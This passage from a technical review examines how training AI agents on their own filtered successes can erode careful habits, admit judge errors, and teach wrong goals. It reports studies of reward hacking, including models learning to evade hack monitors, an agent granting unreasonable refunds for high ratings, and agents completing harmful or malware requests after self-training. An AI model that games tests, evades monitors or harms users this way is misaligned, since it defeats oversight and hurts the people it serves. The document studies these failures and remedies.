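None of these agent experiments trained a policy on its own filtered successes. The nearest evidence is Chaudhry's single-turn arithmetic test, where coverage stayed about the same after both fine-tuning and GRPO. In theory, success-filtered fine-tuning shouldn't make a task unsolvable if the data contain successes on it. The tasks at risk are those with no success in the data, since training on other tasks can still change how the policy handles them. With eight attempts per task, a task the policy solves 2 percent of the time has an 85 percent chance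 of being missing from the data. Tree search could help most with these tasks, by finding a success that eight ordinary attempts would probably miss.

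## What the success test leaves out

A success that only search could find isn't worth training on unless the agent actually completed the task, and did so in a way its developers would accept. An outcome reward is sometimes incorrect about whether the agent completed the task, and it usually doesn't measure how the agent did it.

Expert demonstrations contain habits that nobody wrote into a reward. Someone showing a robot how to fetch a pan also keeps the arm clear of the wine glass beside it, and someone showing a web agent how to order a kettle reads the total before paying. Behaviour cloning copies these habits because it copies everything in the demonstrations, whereas success-filtered fine-tuning copies them only as often as they occur in the successful trajectories.

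Suppose a shopping agent checks the total in 80 percent of its attempts. If checking has no effect on whether an attempt succeeds, the update rule leaves that share at 80 percent. But checking takes extra steps, so careful attempts may hit the step limit more often. If they succeed 70 percent of the time and careless ones 80 percent, the careful share falls to 78 percent after one round, 67 percent after five and 51 percent after ten. The share falls because the filter keeps a slightly smaller fraction of the careful attempts, even though the reward doesn't penalise checking itself.

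The policy can also drift towards more care if careless attempts often end with the wrong kettle and the test detects the mistake. So filtering preserves a habit only where dropping it causes failures that the test can detect. The test usually doesn't detect a scratched table or an unwanted subscription.

Search finds more successes, both careful and careless, and it can increase the proportion of careless ones. If an agent buys two wrong kettles during search and backtracks each time, the saved path shows only the correct purchase, with no check before it. MCTS-EP also discounts the reward at every step, which favours a route without the check when both routes succeed.

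### Where the reward improves on the expert

A policy also learns bad habits from demonstrations, and training with a reward can remove them. Only about a quarter of the Claude trajectories that Zhou and colleagues cloned had succeeded, so their policies started out imitating many failed attempts.

A student model can outperform its teacher. In *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-Grained Evaluation*, Logeswaran, Kim and colleagues (2026) had two large Llama models attempt tasks on popular websites, then trained a 24-billion-parameter model on selected parts of those attempts. The student completed 29.9 percent of 120 travel-booking tasks across 20 live sites, compared with 22.5 percent for the larger of its two teachers, which had 405 billion parameters.

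The experiment is good evidence that a student can beat its teacher, but only weak evidence that filtering out the teacher's mistakes is the reason. A student trained only on complete successes reached 25.0 percent, while one trained on every trajectory, failures included, reached 29.4 percent. The best version used the useful parts of partly successful attempts, but it beat the unfiltered student by less than one task in 120.

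Developers can also keep training on the original demonstrations so that good habits stay in the data, as Guo and colleagues and Tao and colleagues did with their robots. This is sensible, but both teams measured task success, not whether the robots remained careful. Demonstrations can preserve only the habits they show, and records of ordinary shopping trips contain no example of declining to buy stolen goods.

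### When the judge accepts a failure

A judge that accepts 90 percent of successful attempts and 10 percent of failed ones is right nine times in ten. But if 10 of every 100 attempts succeed, the judge accepts 9 of those 10 and also 9 of the 90 failures, so half of the attempts it keeps for fine-tuning are failures.

In general, if a share p of attempts succeed, and the judge accepts a share t of the successes and a share f of the failures, then

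share of kept attempts that failed = f(1 − p) / ( f(1 − p) + t·p ).

With the same judge, the result depends heavily on how hard the task is.

| Attempts that really succeed | Kept attempts that are failures |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7% |
| 30% | 21% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 2% | 84% |

A fallible judge is a problem for the argument behind MCTS-EP, because tree search is most valuable on tasks the policy rarely solves, and the judge's errors do the most damage on those same tasks. More attempts don't help either. If the judge's errors were independent, 50 attempts at a task the agent can't do at all would almost certainly produce at least one false positive.

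Something similar happens when a developer samples many answers and keeps the one with the highest score from a learned reward model. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports experiments in which true quality sometimes rose with the first few samples and then fell as the number grew. Noisy training labels made this worse. In some cases the reward model was so poor that quality fell from the start.

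The harm from false positives also depends on whether they follow a pattern. If the judge's errors are unrelated to what the agent did, a policy that imitates the kept data perfectly would go from 10 percent success to 50 percent after one round and 90 percent after two. Suppose instead that 9 percent of attempts end in a neat but wrong total, and that the judge accepts all of those and no other failures. Success again reaches 50 percent after one round, but it falls to 47 percent after the second, because the policy also learns to produce the wrong totals, which the judge accepts slightly more often than the right ones.

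#### How often web judges are wrong

Real judges miss some kinds of error, including wrong arithmetic. *AdvSim2Real* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) trained a small web agent in a simulated web, with the language model Qwen3.8-27B as the judge. In one task the correct total was 21,042, but the judge accepted attempts that submitted 10,102 and 8,862. In another, it accepted all six attempts, though none reached the correct total of 446.04. The wrong numbers were in the text that the judge read. Hashmi and colleagues selected these cases, so the examples show that such errors happen but not how often.

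A separate test measured how often the judge accepts failed attempts. The agent filled in forms in a real browser, and a program compared each submitted form with the correct values. The judge accepted every attempt that passed the program's check, but also between 7.5 and 10.4 percent of those that failed it. Before training, the judge accepted 140 of 450 attempts and the program only 115, so 18 percent of the attempts the judge accepted were failures. For the last version tested in the browser, the judge accepted 224 attempts and the program 200, which lowers the share to 11 percent. The program also fails attempts that break certain rules, so some of the forms counted as failures may have contained the right values.

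The simulator caused larger errors than the judge did. Before training, the agent completed 75 percent of tasks in the simulator, as scored by the judge, but only 26 percent in the browser, as scored by the program. The simulator sometimes displayed values that the agent had never entered, and it accepted badly formed commands that the browser rejected. Methods that collect successes from predicted pages, such as those of Gao and colleagues and Fang and colleagues, risk similar errors.

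Even so, training on these flawed verdicts raised the agent's success rate in the browser from 26 to 44 percent, which shows that developers can train an agent with an imperfect judge. The agent learned from failures as well as successes, so the gain doesn't measure what fine-tuning on successes alone would achieve.

Other web judges make more mistakes. *WebRetriever* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared four earlier judging methods with human verdicts on attempts across hundreds of websites. Average agreement ranged from 55.5 to 81.0 percent, depending on the method and the language model behind it. The paper's own method, NavEval, reached 91.2 percent.

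That is close to the accuracy of the judge in the example above, and the consequences look similar. People judged that the weakest agent, SeeAct, had completed 9.2 percent of one set of tasks. NavEval's estimate was 11.3 percent, and its verdicts matched people's on 92.2 percent of SeeAct's attempts. If that agreement rate holds for this set of tasks, about 44 percent of the attempts NavEval accepted were failures. The same calculation gives about 15 percent for the strongest agent, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro. Judging errors that have little effect on a leaderboard can therefore still put many failed attempts into a weak agent's training set.

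### Better tests of the result

The most direct remedy is to check results with a program, as Chae and colleagues do on their rebuilt websites. A program will reliably tell 10,102 from 21,042, but it can test for the wrong thing, as some of theirs did. Someone also has to build a site whose database the program can read, which rules out most of the live web.

When a language model has to judge whether an agent succeeded, better evidence helps. NavEval gives the judge a cleaned-up list of the requests that the browser sent to the website, along with the agent's actions and the final screenshot. The requests show which dates and filters the site received. When both methods used the same language model as the judge, NavEval agreed with people 91.2 percent of the time, compared with 81.0 percent for the best earlier method.

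Logeswaran and colleagues check each requirement of a task separately. If the request is for a hotel in Paris from August 2 to August 3, a language model first lists the constraints: the city, the arrival date and the departure date. The judge then finds the corresponding values in the final page and its URL, and the attempt succeeds only if they all match the request. This should catch near misses that a judge might let through if asked for a single verdict. For instance, OpenAI's Operator agent often chose May 14 when the request was for May 15.

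They also found that when a judge could read the agent's past actions, it often counted typing "New York" into a box as successful, whether or not the page had changed. This raised the measured success of one Claude agent from 16.8 to 21.8 percent and made the verdicts match human ones less well. NavEval's judge also reads the actions, but it can use the browser's requests to check whether those actions took effect.

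To reduce errors further, Logeswaran and colleagues used two judges, built on different language models, and kept only the training examples that both selected. In the example with 10 percent success, adding a second judge of the same accuracy would cut the share of failures among the kept examples from half to a tenth, if the judges' mistakes were independent. But both models are given the same pages, so they probably make some of the same mistakes.

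A failed attempt can still supply correct training data if the developer changes the task description to match what the agent did. For example, an agent asked to find a New Orleans hotel for three people on February 8 might get everything right except the number of guests. Logeswaran and colleagues rewrite the request to leave out the number of guests, which makes the attempt a valid example of an easier task. Only about 16,000 of their 150,000 trajectories were complete successes, but about 65,000 had usable opening steps. Training on those steps produced the 29.9 percent result, compared with 25.0 percent for complete successes alone.

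The paper doesn't report how much more accurate it is to judge each constraint separately than to give a single verdict. Since training on all trajectories worked nearly as well as training only on those judged successful, the results can't show that more accurate labels produced a better agent.

Any judge also needs the right definition of success. Dong and colleagues gave agents tasks that required finding a page and extracting information from it. The Gemini agent reached the right page in 43 percent of tasks but returned the right information in only 21 percent. A test that checked only whether the agent reached the page would have accepted about twice as many attempts as it should.

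### A correct score that fits more than one goal

A policy can learn the wrong goal even if the success test is always correct. The standard example is CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agent still jumped over obstacles well but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. The reward had been correct throughout, but going right had earned the same score as going for the coin on every training level.

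The same ambiguity arises with filtered successes. Suppose the task is to buy the cheapest kettle, and in 95 of 100 practice shops the cheapest kettle is also the first search result. An agent that takes the shortcut of always buying the first result succeeds 95 percent of the time. Suppose an agent that compares prices can identify the cheapest kettle in every shop, but needs more steps and runs out of time in 10 percent of attempts. If a policy starts by using each method equally often, the filter raises the shortcut's share to 51 percent after one round and 63 percent after ten. That policy would do worse than before training in a shop that lists its kettles in random order.

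The filter keeps a larger share of shortcut trajectories whenever the tasks that expose the shortcut are rarer than the proper method's extra failures. In this example, those rates are 5 and 10 percent. Improving the judge would not help, because every label is already correct.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) describes such a case in an agent that learned from a memory of past attempts, with no change to its weights. The agent handled customer service requests and received ratings from simulated customers. It behaved safely for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to treat refunds as the way to earn good ratings. Its memory recorded the ratings accurately, but they were consistent with both "please the customer with money" and "solve the customer's problem".

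In a larger test, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 such histories for sales, service, medicine and finance, and gave them to seven language models. In 71.8 percent of cases on average, the models chose an action that had scored well before but harmed the user or the business. None of them did so without the histories. Telling the models to treat the histories as references and decide for themselves lowered the rate to 51.4 percent. The researchers wrote the histories to encourage the shortcut, so the percentages don't estimate how often this would happen in ordinary use.

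#### Reward hacking after correct labels

Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. Removing every hack from the training data doesn't always prevent it. Azarbal and two co-authors showed this in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), using coding problems in which one test case was wrong. In these problems, a hack is a program with a special case written to pass the faulty test.

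In one experiment, researchers sampled solutions from a model instructed to hack, then removed every solution that contained a hack, partly by reading them. They fine-tuned the model on the remaining 146 honest solutions without those instructions, and it became more likely to hack, even on test problems from the same distribution as the training problems.

The likely explanation is the reasoning before each solution. Half of the retained reasoning mentioned a test case, 32 percent stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20 percent pointed out that a test was wrong. The filter checked only the final program, but the supervised loss also trained the model on the reasoning. The model may therefore have learned to think about passing tests, although it never saw an example of cheating on a test.

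This result applies most directly to methods that collect attempts with extra guidance and then hide the guidance during fine-tuning. Tao and colleagues do this with a coach, and Kim and Barke do it with hints. Neither the coach nor the hints encouraged cheating, but whatever the guidance led the policy to think or do during an attempt would also enter the training data. In the plain loop, the policy trains under the same instructions it practised with, so the result applies less directly there.

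Evidence from reinforcement learning is mixed. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, penalised a coding model whenever a monitor flagged a hack. Most training runs still ended in hacking because the model learned to evade the monitors. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a small share of hacked attempts in the fine-tuning data was enough to teach a model to hack, and hacking increased during later reinforcement learning. When the researchers removed those attempts before fine-tuning, hacking stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning and performance on the real task kept improving. Removing hacks is therefore worth doing, but it requires a way to recognise them that the original test lacked.

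#### Making the goals come apart

Including practice tasks on which the wrong goal fails would resolve the ambiguity in the score. If half of the practice shops listed a more expensive kettle first, the shortcut's share would fall from 50 percent to 36 percent after one round and to 15 percent after three.

In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026) build such tasks automatically. Their benchmark, WebStep, has 1,800 tasks on ten self-hosted websites. Many include decoys that have the same title and price as the target on the results page but differ in something visible only on the item's own page, such as the seller. An agent that buys the first plausible item will usually fail.

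WebStep also checks the agent's intermediate steps. A program underneath each site records which items the agent opened and which facts it saw. Three small agents had almost the same success rate, between 34 and 37 percent, but their records showed clear differences. UI-TARS found the right item more often than GUI-Owl (in 49 percent of tasks against 43), while GUI-Owl more often completed the task once it had found the item (79 percent against 74).

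A developer could use such records to discard lucky successes, for example when an agent bought the right bag without opening the page that names the seller. This filter would directly reward checking. Chung and colleagues used the records only to evaluate agents, so it remains untested whether the filter would produce a more careful policy.

For hacks that enter through the reasoning, Azarbal and colleagues propose recontextualization. They generate attempts with instructions that discourage bad behaviour, then train the model on those attempts with more permissive instructions, so that it learns to behave well even when its instructions allow bad behaviour. This reverses the setup that produced the reward hacker.

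### Loss of restraint

An agent should sometimes leave a task incomplete. It should refuse to post a threat, and it should stop and ask when a purchase looks like a mistake. A test that scores completion as 1 and everything else as 0 counts both responses as failures, so the filter removes them from the training data. Patel and colleagues, for example, discarded every attempt in which the model declared the task impossible, including any where it was right.

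Most training sets contain few harmful requests, so a success filter would rarely remove refusals. The agent can still become less likely to refuse, because training on thousands of completed tasks makes it more likely to attempt any task it is given.

#### After self-training

Shao and colleagues measured safety before and after three kinds of self-training. In Absolute-Zero, a model writes its own coding problems and learns by solving them. AgentGen generates environments and planning tasks, then trains an agent on them. SEAgent, which operates a computer, practises on tasks that get harder as it improves.

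All the Absolute-Zero and AgentGen models tested became less safe after training on self-generated data, although the data contained nothing explicitly harmful. In a repeat of the Absolute-Zero training, with tests every ten steps, safety declined gradually over 200 steps. SEAgent refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites before training, but afterwards it carried out the instructions and clicked on the sites.

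This is the closest evidence on what a policy loses by training on its own trajectories. But Shao and colleagues don't describe any of the three methods as success-filtered fine-tuning. They also didn't compare the methods with an equal amount of training on other harmless data, so the decline could come from fine-tuning in general.

The problem also arises when the weights don't change. A coding agent's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 99.4 percent to 54.4 percent when it summarised lessons from its past attempts and read them before each new task. Shao and colleagues also tested a system that uses Monte Carlo tree search to improve an agent's workflow, meaning the sequence of calls it makes to a language model. The search optimised performance on ordinary coding problems, and its score didn't penalise dangerous code. Afterwards the agent completed 83.1 percent of harmful coding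 requests, up from 54.4 percent. The best workflow generated three answers and selected one, and the selection step tended to favour the most fully worked-out answer, even when the request was for malware.

#### After fine-tuning on ordinary web tasks

In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on harmless web tasks, then gave them 63 harmful ones, such as buying illegal goods or sharing private medical files. They report that for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, success on ordinary tasks rose by 20 percentage points, completion of harmful tasks rose by 38 points and refusals fell by 24 points. The model completed about nine times as many ordinary tasks as before fine-tuning, and 2.6 times as many harmful ones.

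| Model | Ordinary web tasks completed | Harmful web tasks completed | Harmful web tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.4% to 22.4% | 23.8% to 61.9% | 31.7% to 7.9% |
| GLM-4-9B | 5.5% to 17.0% | 27.0% to 54.0% | 3.2% to 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.0% to 7.3% | 14.3% to 57.1% | 3.2% to 12.7% |

All three models were trained on the same ready-made set of demonstrations rather than on trajectories they had generated themselves, so the result concerns fine-tuning in general. The models imitated harmless demonstrations and still became more willing to do harm, or at least more able to. This is evidence against the idea that imitation keeps an agent careful while rewards make it reckless.

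Improved ability explains part of the increase. Before fine-tuning, Llama completed only 4 of 165 ordinary web tasks, so it lacked the skill to do much harm on a website. Refusal rates are a better measure of restraint, and on the web tasks they fell only for Llama. The other two models very rarely refused before fine-tuning and did so slightly more often afterwards.

The agent's instructions, which included the line "try your best not to reject user's demand", may also have contributed to the drop in refusals. Llama refused 20 of the 63 harmful tasks before fine-tuning despite this line, and only 5 afterwards, so it may have learned to follow the line more closely.

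The results for code are more consistent. All three models refused fewer requests to run harmful code after fine-tuning on harmless coding tasks. Llama's refusal rate fell from 15.2 to 2.6 percent, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's fell from 19.9 to 3.1 percent. The exact figures deserve some caution, because elsewhere in the paper what appears to be the same Llama web agent completes 76.2 percent of the harmful tasks and refuses none.

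### Keeping restraint in the training

One remedy is to count an attempt as a success only if the agent also follows the rules. In the browser test that Hashmi and colleagues built, a form with all the right values still fails if the agent broke a rule. Each form has two fields that the agent must leave alone and two buttons that it must never press, and some tasks also require it to review the form before submitting. ST-WebAgentBench, a benchmark for the safety of web agents, takes the same approach.

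If such a test were used to filter training data and counted paying without checking the total as a failure, it would remove every such purchase in the first round and prevent the slow decline in the earlier example. But Hashmi and colleagues used their rule check only for evaluation, and trained the agent on the language model's judgments. A rule check also covers only the rules that someone has thought to write down. Preserving the robot's habit of keeping clear of the wine glass would require its own sensor and rule.

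A model needs training examples of refusals, because a filter can't keep behaviour that never occurs during practice. A developer could mix harmful requests into the practice tasks and count a refusal as success. Shao and colleagues tried the simpler approach of adding a short round of safety training after self-training. One Absolute-Zero model's share of safe responses rose from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, still below its level before self-training. This is weak evidence for restoring safety afterwards, and it leaves open whether safety examples throughout training would have prevented the decline.

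Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, deliberately damaged a model by training it on racist descriptions of faces, and its answers to unrelated questions also became harmful. Here too, further fine-tuning on harmless examples substantially reduced the problem but didn't remove it. The racist descriptions were far worse than anything a success filter would normally keep, so the size of the effect doesn't carry over to success-filtered data.

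Hahm and colleagues got much larger improvements without retraining. They had noticed that a refusal depends heavily on its first few words. Before fine-tuning, every refusal Llama gave to the harmful web tasks began with "I cannot". When they forced the fine-tuned agent to begin with "I can't", it refused every harmful web task, but its success on ordinary tasks fell from 22.4 to 10.3 percent.

The researchers therefore searched for better openings. A language model proposed 100 of them over 20 rounds, and they scored each one on how often the agent refused harmful tasks and completed harmless ones. The best openings raised refusals by an average of 68 points on web tasks and 45 points on code, and reduced ordinary success by only 1.8 points.

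The large effect of a few words suggests that fine-tuning had suppressed the models' ability to refuse rather than erased it. Measurements inside the Llama agent support this, since its internal activity still distinguished harmful words from harmless ones even when it complied. An opening phrase may therefore recover refusals, which a model learns before it becomes an agent. It is less likely to recover habits that come only from the demonstrations, such as checking a total before paying, because it can't prompt an agent to do something that no longer appears in its training data.
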